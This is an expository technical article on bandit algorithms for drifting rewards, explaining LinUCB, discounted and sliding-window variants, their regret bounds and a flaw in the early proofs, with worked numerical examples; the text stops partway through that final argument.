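# Non-stationary bandit algorithms: how discounted LinUCB and related methods handle drifting rewards

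## Contextual bandits and the ways their rewards can drift

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only how well that action did. The name comes from the example of a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play on each pull. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees information called the context before each choice, and the best action may depend on it. Websites use contextual bandit algorithms to choose news stories, products and advertisements, and the same mathematics applies to setting prices and assigning medical treatments.

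Most of these algorithms assume that the relation between context, action and reward never changes. In practice, stories become outdated and readers' tastes shift. Non-stationary bandit algorithms drop this assumption and try to adapt as the relation changes.

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies the main panel of Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one story at a time from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. Each visit is one round. The algorithm receives a description of the visitor and of the stories in the pool, picks one story to feature, and records a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so a story's expected reward is its click rate. If the visitor ignores a story about pensions, the algorithm doesn't learn whether she would have clicked on one about football. It therefore has to use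 some visits to learn about stories that look second-best (exploration) and feature the story that looks best so far on the rest (exploitation).

### LinUCB step by step

LinUCB, which Li and colleagues proposed for this task, combines a linear model of the reward with a measure of how uncertain the model's estimates are.

The context is a list of d numbers, written x. In the Yahoo test, d was six, with five numbers measuring how closely the visitor matched each of five groups of readers, plus a constant 1. LinUCB assumes that the expected reward of story a is a weighted sum of these numbers, xᵀθₐ. The learner has to estimate the weights θₐ separately for each story.

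It does so by ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors on past data plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the estimate from running wild while data are few. For each story the computation needs only two running totals. A matrix A starts as the identity matrix and collects the products xxᵀ for every context in which the story ran. A vector b starts at zero and collects the same contexts, each multiplied by its reward. The estimate is then

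θ̂ₐ = A⁻¹b.

LinUCB adds an exploration bonus, α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), to the estimated reward. The bonus is large when LinUCB has rarely shown the story to visitors like the current one, and it shrinks as more of them see it. The constant α controls the overall amount of exploration. Li and colleagues derive the formula from a confidence interval. If the rewards are independent given the contexts and α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), the true expected reward lies within one bonus of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 per cent confidence, α is about 2.36. They add that this value may be more conservative than an application needs, and in their own test they tuned α on one day of data.

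LinUCB features the story with the highest sum of estimate and bonus, then observes whether the user clicks. It adds xxᵀ to that story's A and the reward times x to its b, leaving A and b unchanged for all other stories.

In the simplest case, the context is only the constant 1. After n showings, A equals n + 1 and the estimate is the number of clicks divided by n + 1, which is almost the plain average. The bonus is α/√(n + 1), so with α = 1 it is 0.1 after 99 showings and 0.01 after 9,999.

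LinUCB got 12.5 per cent more clicks on Yahoo's data than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context. Li and colleagues measured this by replaying a log in which Yahoo had picked stories at random and keeping only the visits where LinUCB would have picked the same story. Their proof that the replay gives unbiased results assumes that visits are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so the test also relies on stationarity.

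*Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Target runs LinUCB on product pages, using 24 context features to choose and order seven of eighteen recommendation panels. In a live test of almost two weeks, the click-through rate on the web was 4.9 per cent higher than with a fixed, rule-based order. This is decent evidence that LinUCB beats a fixed layout, but the test was too short to show how it handles slow changes in what shoppers want.

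Much of the work on drifting rewards uses a linear model with a single unknown vector θ for all actions and a feature vector for each action that combines information about the visitor and the story. Separate weights for each story are a special case, obtained by stacking all the θₐ into one long θ and giving each story a feature vector that is zero except in the positions of that story's weights. From here on, θ is that single vector, and θₜ is its true value in round t.

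### Why LinUCB adapts slowly

LinUCB's update only adds terms to A and b, so a click from last year counts as much as one from a minute ago.

Suppose that a story earns an average reward of 0.8 for n rounds and then drops to 0.2, while an alternative averages 0.5 throughout. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the story's average after m further rounds is (0.8n + 0.2m)/(n + m). This falls to 0.5 only when m = n, so the learner keeps featuring the story for as long as it had previously done well. If the story did well for 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 0.3 clicks a round for another 1,000 rounds, or 300 clicks in total. If it did well for 100,000 rounds, the delay is 100,000 rounds.

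In general the delay is n × (old reward − alternative)/(alternative − new reward), which can be far longer than n when the new reward is only just below the alternative. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) simulates such a case with UCB-1, a relative of LinUCB that ignores context and scores each action by its average reward plus a bonus. Over 10,000 rounds, one action gave a reward of 0.5, another gave 0.3, and a third gave 0.4 except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it gave 0.9. UCB-1 switched to the third action soon after its reward rose, because it had tried that action so rarely that its bonus was still large. After the reward fell, UCB-1 took a very long time to return to the action that gave 0.5. By the formula, about 2,000 rounds at 0.9 need about 8,000 rounds at 0.4 to bring the average down to 0.5, and only 5,000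 rounds remained. The bonus speeds up the return only a little, because by then both actions have been tried many times and their bonuses are small and similar.

Drift is harder to handle when an action the learner has stopped choosing improves because, unlike in these examples, the change does not appear in the data. Suppose the featured story has a steady average reward of 0.5, while another story's average has risen from 0.3 in its early showings to 0.9. LinUCB no longer shows the second story, so that story's A and b stay the same, and with a fixed α, so does its bonus. If its estimate and bonus add up to 0.4, LinUCB will keep showing the featured story indefinitely, unless that story has a long run of low rewards, and will lose an average of 0.4 in reward per round with no sign of a problem in the data.

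UCB-1 does somewhat better because its bonus grows slowly with time, so it occasionally retries every action. But over T rounds it plays an inferior action only about log T times, so the wait between tries grows roughly in proportion to the time elapsed. The waits are still short early in a run, as in the simulation at round 3,000, but they become very long later.

Garivier and Moulines proved that this problem extends beyond UCB-1. Suppose that, when the reward distributions stay fixed, a learner can expect to lose R in reward over T rounds compared with always playing the best action. Under mild conditions on how often the learner tries the worst action, there is a second environment, identical except that this action becomes the best one for a stretch of rounds, in which the learner loses at least a constant times T/R. The proof divides the T rounds into blocks. A learner that seldom plays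 the worst action must almost never play it in some of the blocks, and if the action improves during one of those, the learner's data look nearly the same as they would have without the improvement.

For UCB-1, R is of order log T, so the loss in the changed world is at least of order T/log T. With a million rounds, that is about 72,000, constants aside. Because the two losses multiply to at least a constant times T, no learner can keep both below the order of √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. A learner that reacts to changes must explore more, and so lose more, when rewards are stable. Wu, Iyer and Wang (2018), in *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment*, conclude that the losses of algorithms that don't model changes at all grow in proportion to time.

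Systems that do not explore are even more vulnerable to drift. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) points out that popular neural-network recommenders learn from historical data alone and can get stuck with a poor policy when users' behaviour changes. Retraining such a model is often expensive, and it helps only to the extent that the log contains the right observations. The same limit applies to bandit learners. Discounting, which gives old data less weight, lets an estimate follow a fall in reward that the learner observes, but the learner can discover that a neglected story has improved only by showing it again.

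### What changes, and how fast

Three things can change in a contextual bandit: the reward of an action in a given context, the mix of contexts, and the set of available actions.

Reward drift is a change in the expected reward of an action in a given context. Wu and colleagues give the example of sports fans who lose interest in a sport after its championship and start to follow another. These fans then click on different stories, but the learner is not told that their interests have changed.

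Context drift is a change in how often each context occurs, while the reward of each action in each context stays the same. On election night, a news site may draw many more politics readers than usual, though each kind of reader clicks as before. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) studies a similar setting, in which the distribution of contexts varies between episodes while each user's best action stays fixed. Context drift can be harmless for a learner that models how reward depends on context, unless the model fits some contexts better than others.

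Research on prediction from data streams makes the same distinction in terms of probabilities. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call it real drift when the probability of an outcome given the features changes, and virtual drift when only the distribution of the features changes. Their medical example of real drift is a new strain of an illness, after which the same symptoms point to different diseases. Their example of virtual drift is a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data, while the relationship between measurements and weather stays the same. Both kinds of drift can happen at once.

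Whether a change counts as reward drift depends on what the context includes. Suppose readers prefer light stories at weekends. If the context leaves out the day of the week, the learner faces reward drift every Saturday. Adding the day means that the reward function stays stable and only the contexts vary. *A Linear Bandit for Seasonal Environments* (2020) notes that practitioners often handle seasonal patterns by adding such information to the context. This works only for changes that someone foresaw and can measure.

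The set of available actions changes too. Yahoo's editors added and removed stories all the time. In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe online advertising, where caps on how often a person may see an ad, or an advertiser's spending schedule, can make an ad ineligible for the next visitor. The best available action can then change from one round to the next even though nobody's preferences have changed. Ordinary LinUCB handles this fairly well. It gives a new story an estimate of zero and a full-sized bonus, which tends to get the story an early trial, and it skips stories that have left the pool.

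The speed of a change matters as much as its kind, because it determines how useful old data are. After a sudden change, such as the end of the sports season, only data collected since then are sure to be reliable. Wu and colleagues model this as a piecewise-stationary environment, in which rewards are constant except for jumps at a limited number of unknown times.

Gradual change has no such dividing line. A news story loses value as it ages, so each click on it is a slightly worse guide to its present value than the next one. Khan and Sadaoui use "gradual" only for a transition in which the old and new patterns are mixed and the new one slowly takes over, and "incremental" for a change that passes through intermediate states. In linear bandit theory, gradual drift usually means incremental change, with θ moving a little in every round. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted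 Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, regard such drift as the common case in real applications.

Recurring change brings an earlier state back, as when holiday shopping returns every winter. Holiday data that were misleading in spring become useful again in December, and a learner that has discarded them must start over. *A Linear Bandit for Seasonal Environments* discusses recommendation data in which the moments of change are plainly visible in hindsight, but estimates of them from the first few hours or days would have been unreliable.

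### Measuring drift and what it costs

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with some ideal. When θ never changes and the set of actions is fixed, the ideal is the single best action. If θ changes, that comparison can be useless. Suppose one story yields a reward of 0.8 per round for n rounds and 0.2 for the next n, while another yields 0.5 throughout. A learner that always features the first story collects 0.8n + 0.2n = n, the same total as always featuring the second. It therefore has zero regret against the best single action, even though it featured the worse story for half the rounds.

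Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action of each round instead. With aₜ for the feature vector of the chosen action, it is

R_T = Σₜ [max aᵀθₜ − aₜᵀθₜ],

where the sum runs over the T rounds and the maximum over the actions available in round t. In the example the ideal earns 0.8n and then 0.5n, so the dynamic regret is 0.3n. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, the paper that introduced discounted LinUCB, use this measure, and so do Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*. If dynamic regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing a fixed share for as long as it runs.

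How small dynamic regret can be depends on how much the world moves, and researchers measure that in two ways. The number of changes, Γ_T, counts the rounds in which θ differs from its value the round before. The path length adds up the distances it travels:

P_T = Σₜ ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖, for t from 2 to T.

Some papers, including one by Russac and colleagues, write B_T for the same quantity. Path length is useful because it limits how far rewards can shift. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the expected reward of an action with fixed features cannot change by more than the path length.

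Suppose θ has two entries, one for sport and one for politics, and moves a quarter of the way round the unit circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as readers turn from sport to politics. If it moves in k equal steps, the path length is 2k·sin(π/(4k)). This is 1.41 for one step and 1.53 for two, and it approaches the arc length, π/2 or about 1.57, as the number of steps grows. If θ instead jumps once from (1, 0) to the opposite point, (−1, 0), the path length is 2. (A negative reward makes no sense for clicks, but the theory allows it.) The jump has a longer path than the quarter turn but only one change, while a quarter turn spread over 1,000 steps has 1,000 changes. This is why theorists use the number of changes, Γ_T, for piecewise-stationary environments and the path length, P_T, for gradual drift. The story that fell from 0.8 to 0.2 beside a steady alternative has one change and a path length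 of 0.6.

Neither number measures difficulty exactly. If two stories both lose 0.1, θ moves by about 0.14 but the best choice stays the same. A seasonal preference adds to the path length at every swing, even though θ only alternates between the same two values. Both numbers are zero when only the contexts or the available actions change, even if the best action is different in every round, as in the advertising case of Hu and colleagues.

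## How discounted LinUCB forgets

LinUCB gives every observation the same weight, however old it is. In discounted LinUCB, the learner multiplies its totals by a discount factor γ just below 1 each round before adding the new observation, so an observation that is k rounds old has a weight of γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, an observation from 100 rounds ago has a weight of 0.37, and one from 500 rounds ago has a weight of 0.007.

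Over a long run, the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum is the effective memory, but it isn't a sharp limit. The latest 100 rounds carry only 63 per cent of the total weight, and older rounds carry the rest.

### Discounted UCB

Before discounting was used in LinUCB, Kocsis and Szepesvári applied it to a bandit algorithm that ignores context, in *Discounted UCB*, a set of slides for a 2006 research challenge. For each action i, the learner keeps a discounted sum of rewards, sᵢ, and a discounted count of plays, nᵢ. Every round, it multiplies all the sums and counts by γ, then adds the new reward to the played action's sum and 1 to its count. The estimated reward is sᵢ/nᵢ, and the bonus is √(v·ln n/nᵢ), where n is the total of all the counts and v is the estimated variance of a yes-or-no reward, with a minimum of 0.002.

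Kocsis and Szepesvári tried effective memories from 100 to 100,000 rounds. They also asked whether regret could be bounded in terms of how fast the response rates vary. Garivier and Moulines proved such bounds for sudden changes, using the bonus 2B√(ξ·ln n/nᵢ), where B is the largest possible reward and ξ is a constant above ½. The factor of 2 makes this bonus twice as large as UCB-1's. In their proof, half of the bonus covers random noise and the other half covers the error in the estimate from outdated observations, once that error has become small enough, some time after each change.

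Take the story from the background example, whose average reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2 while an alternative stays at 0.5. If the story had already run for much longer than the effective memory, its discounted average m rounds after the drop is

0.2 + 0.6γᵐ.

With γ = 0.99, this falls to 0.5 after about 69 rounds, at a cost of some 21 clicks. With the plain average, the delay was as long as the story's whole good period. If the alternative earned only 0.25, the discounted learner would switch after about 247 rounds, and the plain average would need eleven times the good period. (These figures leave out the exploration bonus.)

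Discounting also makes the learner eventually retry every action, however poor its record, so it can discover that a neglected action has improved. While an action goes unplayed, its reward sum and its count shrink by the same factor, so its estimated reward stays the same. But its exploration bonus grows as the count falls, doubling about every 138 rounds when γ = 0.99.

### One round of D-LinUCB

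Discounted LinUCB, or D-LinUCB, which Russac and colleagues introduced, does the same with LinUCB's matrix and vector. The learner stores a matrix V, which corresponds to LinUCB's A, a second matrix Ṽ, which it uses only for the bonus, and a vector b. It starts with V = Ṽ = λI, b = 0 and θ̂ = 0, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. (LinUCB as described earlier has λ = 1.)

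At the start of a round, the learner receives the feature vector a of each available action and computes the multiplier for its bonuses:

β = √λ·S + σ√(2·ln(1/δ) + d·ln(1 + L²u/(λd))).

Here u is the sum of the squared weights of all observations so far, 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …. L is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and S is an upper limit on the length of θ. The constant σ describes how noisy the rewards are, and σ = ½ is always enough for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound behind the formula fails with probability at most δ.

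The learner then gives each action the score

aᵀθ̂ + β√(aᵀV⁻¹ṼV⁻¹a),

plays the action with the highest score and observes its reward r. With a now standing for the features of that action, the updates are

V ← γV + aaᵀ + (1 − γ)λI,

Ṽ ← γ²Ṽ + aaᵀ + (1 − γ²)λI,

b ← γb + ra,

θ̂ ← V⁻¹b.

The new θ̂ is the ridge-regression estimate with each squared error multiplied by its discounted weight. If γ = 1, the last terms in the updates of V and Ṽ are zero, the two matrices stay equal, and the square root becomes LinUCB's √(aᵀV⁻¹a). Like LinUCB, the algorithm never needs to look up past observations.

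The multiplier β replaces LinUCB's constant α. Our running example has two stories and no context, so d = 2 and each story has its own entry in θ. With γ = 0.99, λ = L = S = 1, σ = ½ and δ = 0.05, β starts at 2.2, rises to about 2.8 and stays there, because u can't exceed 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50. Without discounting, u would be the number of past rounds, and β would keep growing slowly.

### Why there are two matrices

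The noise in a weighted average depends on the squares of the weights. Suppose a learner averages two equally noisy observations with weights of 1 and 0.5. The result is (r₁ + 0.5r₂)/1.5, and its variance is (1² + 0.5²)/1.5² ≈ 0.56 times that of a single observation. The numerator sums the squared weights, and the denominator is the square of the summed weights. In D-LinUCB, V⁻¹ṼV⁻¹ is the matrix form of this fraction, because Ṽ contains the squared weights and V contains the weights themselves.

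If the learner plays one story every round with γ = 0.99, the entry for that story in V levels off at 100, ignoring the penalty, because the 1 per cent it loses each round then equals the 1 it gains. The entry in Ṽ levels off at 50.25, so the fraction is 50.25/100², or 1/199, and the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of 199 observations. For any γ, the equivalent number of observations is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is nearly twice the effective memory when γ is close to 1.

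This noise never goes away. With γ = 0.99, the estimated click rate for a story that half of all visitors click on has a typical error of about 0.035, even if nothing changes for a million rounds. LinUCB would have reduced that error to 0.005 after 10,000 rounds. The discounted learner therefore can't reliably tell a click rate of 0.50 from one of 0.52.

The same fraction appears in the noise bound that Garivier and Moulines proved for discounted UCB, but their bonus uses the simpler 1/nᵢ. Their 2011 slides list a bonus based on the squared weights as a possible refinement.

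### Doing without the second matrix

Wang and colleagues found a way to drop Ṽ. Their algorithm, LB-WeightUCB, computes θ̂ exactly as D-LinUCB does but gives each action the score

aᵀθ̂ + β√(aᵀV⁻¹a).

Rescaling the data justifies this. Each past observation has a weight w, and its features and reward are both multiplied by √w. The products aaᵀ and ra are then multiplied by w, so ordinary ridge regression on the rescaled data produces the discounted estimate. Rescaling also multiplies the noise by √w. Since w is never more than 1, the noise does not grow, and the standard confidence bound for LinUCB applies. The only change to the formula for β is that u becomes the sum of the weights instead of the sum of their squares.

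Russac and colleagues needed a special version of the confidence bound for weighted data. They also measured the errors from drift and from noise in different ways, and their way of measuring noise introduced the second matrix. Wang and colleagues measure both errors with the matrix V alone and obtain a regret guarantee at least as good.

The simpler bonus is larger because the standard bound uses the noise level of a new observation for every rescaled one, although the old ones are less noisy. For a story that the learner plays every round, the square root is about 0.10 instead of 0.07. With the slightly larger β, the bonus in the running example is 0.28, compared with 0.20 for D-LinUCB.

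### Topping up the penalty

Discounting V also discounts the λI it started with. Without a correction, only 0.004 per cent of the original penalty would be left after 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.99. V would then be close to zero in any direction the learner had not played for a while, and a few noisy observations could make the estimate very inaccurate. A direction here is a combination of features, such as "sport, and popular with young readers". Russac and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the chosen actions will keep covering every direction.

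Adding (1 − γ)λI each round keeps the regularization term at λI, since γλ + (1 − γ)λ = λ. Ṽ is multiplied by γ² each round, so the term added to it is (1 − γ²)λI.

In their proof, Russac and colleagues write the same estimate with growing weights. Old observations keep their weights, the new observation in round t gets the larger weight γ⁻ᵗ, and the penalty grows at the same rate. The two forms are mathematically equivalent because multiplying all the weights and the penalty by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged. In standard double-precision arithmetic, however, the growing weights overflow after about 70,600 rounds when γ = 0.99.

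### How a neglected action returns

Unlike V, the vector b gets no top-up. In a direction that the learner no longer plays, b shrinks towards zero while V settles at λ, so the estimated reward fades to zero. The bonus rises towards a ceiling of βL/√λ, which is what an untried action would get, so the learner eventually treats an action it has stopped playing as if it were new.

The bonus for an unplayed story starts growing later in D-LinUCB than in discounted UCB. Each round the story goes unplayed, its entry in V and the square root of its entry in Ṽ both shrink by a factor of γ. Their ratio stays the same, because scaling all the weights in an average equally doesn't make the average noisier. The bonus grows noticeably only once the old data have lost so much weight that the penalty makes up a substantial part of V. If the bonus used only V, its square root would be 1/√V, which would start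 growing at once.

The table follows a story in the running example that averaged 0.3 while the learner played it every round for a long time. It leaves out random noise.

| Rounds since last play | Estimated reward | Bonus in D-LinUCB | Bonus with one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 2.22 |
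| 1,000 | 0.00 | 2.76 | 2.85 |

Suppose the learner dropped this story for one that steadily earns 0.5. In D-LinUCB, the dropped story's score overtakes the other story's after about 285 rounds, and the learner tries it again. With one matrix, this happens after about 130 rounds. LinUCB with a fixed α might never try it again.

These trials reduce the reward if the neglected story has not improved. With the one-matrix bonus, the learner in this example would eventually show the worse story in about 27 per cent of rounds, at an average loss of 0.05 per round. The loss is this large because an effective memory of 100 rounds is short and β has to be large enough for the worst case. A longer memory or a smaller β would reduce the loss, but the learner would then take longer to detect an improvement.

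Real feature vectors usually overlap, so the learner may not need to show a story to keep that story's estimate current. If two stories have similar features, showing one also updates the estimate for the other and keeps its bonus down. This is efficient as long as the rewards of both stories depend on the same θ.

### Drift is not part of the bonus

The error in the estimate has a part due to drift and a part due to noise and the penalty. If ηₛ is the noise in the reward of round s, wₛ is the present weight of that round and aₛ is the feature vector of the action played, then

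θ̂ − θₜ = V⁻¹Σₛwₛaₛaₛᵀ(θₛ − θₜ) + V⁻¹(Σₛwₛηₛaₛ − λθₜ).

The first term is the drift error. It is zero if θ has not moved, and otherwise it pulls the estimate towards past values. The second term contains the noise and the penalty's pull towards zero, and D-LinUCB's bonus covers only this term. Russac and colleagues state that, when θ moves, their confidence region need not contain its current value. With high probability, the region instead contains a weighted blend of past and present values.

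For the story that dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, the estimate 50 rounds after the change is about 0.56, ignoring noise. D-LinUCB's confidence interval at that point is about 0.37 to 0.76, which excludes the true value of 0.2. The interval doesn't include the true value again until about 110 rounds after the change. Anyone who reads it as a 95 per cent confidence interval for the present reward will be misled just after a change.

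A larger bonus would not obviously help. Zhao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the drift error for a learner that restarts periodically, and this limit is the same for every action. Adding it to every score would not change which action scores highest, so the learner can omit it and avoid a calculation that requires knowing how far θ has moved.

### Sliding windows and restarts

A sliding window gives the last τ rounds a weight of 1 and all earlier rounds a weight of 0. Garivier and Moulines introduced a version without context, which estimates an action's reward by its plain average within the window and sets the bonus according to how often the learner played the action in that window. In the linear version, the learner adds the newest aaᵀ to V and subtracts the one that entered τ rounds earlier, then updates b in the same way using ra.

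A sliding-window learner has to store each observation in its window so that it can subtract it later. With 50 features and a window of 10,000 rounds, that takes 510,000 numbers for the window alone. D-LinUCB stores about 5,100 numbers for the same features, however long its effective memory is.

The sliding window takes less computing time than D-LinUCB. Its work per round doesn't depend on τ, and it inverts only one matrix. When Zhao and colleagues timed runs of 50,000 rounds, the sliding window took about as long as an algorithm with no forgetting, while D-LinUCB took nearly twice as long because of its second matrix. The one-matrix version of D-LinUCB should close most of that gap.

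A sliding window of 199 rounds is comparable to a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Both give estimates as noisy as an average of 199 observations. The data behind each estimate are 99 rounds old on average, so both estimates lag equally behind a reward that rises or falls at a steady rate.

Discounting and a sliding window respond differently to a sudden change. When the story's reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the discounted average reaches 0.5 after 69 rounds and the window's average after 100. But after 199 rounds the window contains no data from before the change, and its average is 0.2, apart from noise. The discounted average is still 0.28, because the old data keep 14 per cent of the weight. Discounting therefore switches sooner when the alternative is much better than the new reward, and later when the two are close. If the alternative earned 0.25, the window would switch after about 183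 rounds and discounting after about 247.

The window also requires a larger β in the bonus. The proof that the confidence bound for discounting holds in all rounds at once fails when observations are removed. Russac and colleagues instead prove the window's bound for each round separately and divide the permitted failure probability among all T rounds, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(T/δ). For a million rounds of the running example, this raises β from 2.8 to about 4.3.

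The simplest way to forget old data is to restart the algorithm periodically. RestartUCB (Zhao et al.) runs ordinary LinUCB for H rounds, resets V to λI and b to zero, and repeats. It stores one matrix and no past observations, so it needs about half as much memory as D-LinUCB. Periodic restarts are a form of discounting in which γ is 0 at each restart and 1 in every other round.

How quickly RestartUCB reacts depends on when the change occurs. Suppose the story's reward drops j rounds after a restart, and the learner has played that story since the restart. Its average needs another j rounds to fall to 0.5, but the next restart may come first, after H − j rounds. With H = 200, the delay is therefore at most 100 rounds, and it is close to zero if the change falls just before or just after a restart. However, the learner has to explore every direction again after each restart, even if nothing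 has changed. Discounting spreads this relearning over time, which suits gradual drift. In the simulations of Zhao and colleagues, discounting did best under gradual drift, while restarts did best after sudden changes.

### Random bonuses and curved reward models

β grows with the number of features. If only the number of features in the running example changes, from 2 to 50, β levels off at 4.2 instead of 2.8. Kim and Tewari (2020) argue in *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* that this makes D-LinUCB too cautious in practice, and they propose two ways to explore at random instead.

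In D-RandLinUCB, the learner draws a new multiplier each round and uses it in place of β for every action. It computes the estimate and both matrices as in discounted LinUCB. The learner explores when the multiplier is large and mostly follows its estimates when the multiplier is small.

D-LinTS, a discounted form of Thompson sampling, adds random noise to θ̂, with more noise in the directions where the estimate is less certain. The learner then plays the action that would be best if the altered θ̂ were true. This has almost the same effect as drawing a separate multiplier for each action. But instead of computing a bonus for every action, the learner only has to find the best action for a given θ, which can be done quickly for some very large or infinite sets of actions. The regret guarantee for D-LinTS is slightly weaker, though, and depends on the number of actions.

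Other variants replace the linear reward model, which can predict a click rate below 0 or above 1. Generalised linear bandits avoid this by setting the expected reward to μ(aᵀθ), where μ is a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped logistic curve for clicks or an exponential curve for counts. The learner picks the θ that makes the past rewards most likely, giving older rewards less weight.

Earlier algorithms of this kind had to move the estimate back into a permitted region whenever it strayed outside. This can be a hard optimization problem, and drift makes it necessary more often. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (Russac, Faury and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic and Poisson models can do without this step. It also reduces a factor in the bonus from 1/c to 1/√c, where c is the smallest slope of the curve μ over the permitted region. For click rates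 below 1 per cent, this lowers the factor from about 1,000 to about 32. The analysis covers only sudden changes. Wang and colleagues later extended the guarantees to gradual drift, using a single matrix and a simpler correction step.

Discounting loses one of its main advantages when the model is curved. Because θ sits inside μ, the learner generally can't compute the exact estimate from a few running totals. It has to keep its past observations, or at least those that still have appreciable weight, and refit the model to them each round.

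## How fast to forget, and what the regret guarantees promise

A learner that forgets slowly averages away more noise, but its estimates lag further behind changing rewards. The discount factor, the window length and the restart period all control this trade-off. Theorists have derived formulas for the best setting and upper bounds on the resulting regret. The first proofs contained a faulty step, and the corrected formulas differ from the originals by a factor of about five in one standard example.

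### Balancing lag against noise

Suppose a learner plays the same story every round, and the story's average reward falls by v per round. With an effective memory of τ rounds, the discounted estimate lags by about τ rounds, so it is too high by about vτ. This drift error is the estimate's bias. The estimate is also about as noisy as a plain average of 2τ observations, so its typical noise error is σ/√(2τ), and its variance is the square of that.

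For v = 0.0001 and σ = ½, the errors are:

| Effective memory (rounds) | Drift error | Noise error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 146 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| 500 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| 2,000 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.208 |

The sum is smallest at τ = (σ/(2√2·v))^(2/3), which is about 146 rounds here. The best memory is therefore proportional to v^(−2/3), and the remaining error is proportional to v^(1/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best memory is four times as long and the error halves.

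A learner with d features has more weights to estimate from the same rewards. This raises the noise part of its regret over T rounds to the order of dT/√τ, where "order" leaves out constants and logarithms, as it does from here on. Suppose each movement of θ distorts the estimates by no more than its own length, for about τ rounds. The drift part is then of order τP_T, and the two parts are equal when

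τ = (dT/P_T)^(2/3).

The total regret is then of order

d^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3).

Russac and colleagues recommend this setting for D-LinUCB, in the form γ = 1 − (P_T/(dT))^(2/3). Discounting never removes old data completely, so in their proof they introduce a cut-off at an age of about log T/(1 − γ) rounds. They treat data newer than this like the contents of a sliding window. Older data have so little combined weight that their effect on the regret is negligible.

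The balance is different for sudden changes. Each change can mislead the learner for about τ rounds, so Γ_T changes add up to about Γ_T·τ regret. If the best action is ahead of the others by a fixed margin, a learner without context needs only a few trials of each inferior action per memory length, which adds about T/τ regret. The best memory is then about √(T/Γ_T), and the regret is of order √(Γ_T·T). Garivier and Moulines proved this bound for discounting and windows. Its constant depends on the margin, so the bound is weak when the margin is tiny.

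### The best possible rate

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, studied a sliding-window version of LinUCB. They also proved that for every algorithm there is an environment with path length P_T in which the regret is at least of order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3).

Hu and colleagues sketch a proof of this kind, in which an opponent divides the T rounds into blocks of H rounds. At the start of each block, the opponent randomly picks which of two actions will be better and makes the difference between them about 1/√H. Detecting a difference that small takes about H observations, so the learner is unsure for much of the block and loses about √H over the block. The opponent then picks again at random, so what the learner found out no longer helps.

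Each new choice moves θ by about 1/√H, and there are T/H blocks, so the path length is about T/H^(3/2). If the path length is limited to P_T, the opponent can use blocks of H = (T/P_T)^(2/3) rounds. The learner's total loss is then (T/H)·√H = T/√H, which equals T^(2/3)·P_T^(1/3). With a million rounds and a path length of 10, the blocks last about 2,150 rounds and the loss is of order 21,500. If nothing changed, the loss would be of order √T, or 1,000. A richer set of actions with d features multiplies the loss under drift by d^(2/3).

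This lower bound has the same form as the regret in the balancing calculation. Cheung and colleagues claimed a matching upper bound for sliding windows, as did Russac and colleagues for discounting, Kim and Tewari for their randomised methods, and Zhao and colleagues for periodic restarts in the first version of their paper. If these claims had been right, no algorithm could have improved on simple forgetting by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

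### The error in the proofs

All four claims depended on the balancing calculation's assumption that a change in θ distorts the estimate by no more than the size of that change. This is true with a single feature because, apart from noise and the penalty, the estimate is a weighted average of past values of θ, and such an average cannot be further from the present value than θ has moved. With several features, the estimate is not an ordinary average.

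Consider a learner that gives equal weight to all data in its current window or block. Its drift error is V⁻¹Σₛaₛaₛᵀ(θₛ − θₜ). The difference θₛ − θₜ is the sum of all the steps θ took between rounds s and t. Grouping the terms by step gives

drift error = ΣₚV⁻¹Aₚ(θₚ − θₚ₊₁),

where Aₚ is the sum of aₛaₛᵀ over the rounds up to p. The matrix M = V⁻¹Aₚ therefore determines how much the step after round p affects the estimate. V consists of Aₚ, the data collected later and the penalty, so M resembles the fraction of the data that is older than the step. With one feature, it is a number between 0 and 1. The proofs needed the equivalent for matrices, which is that M never makes a vector longer.

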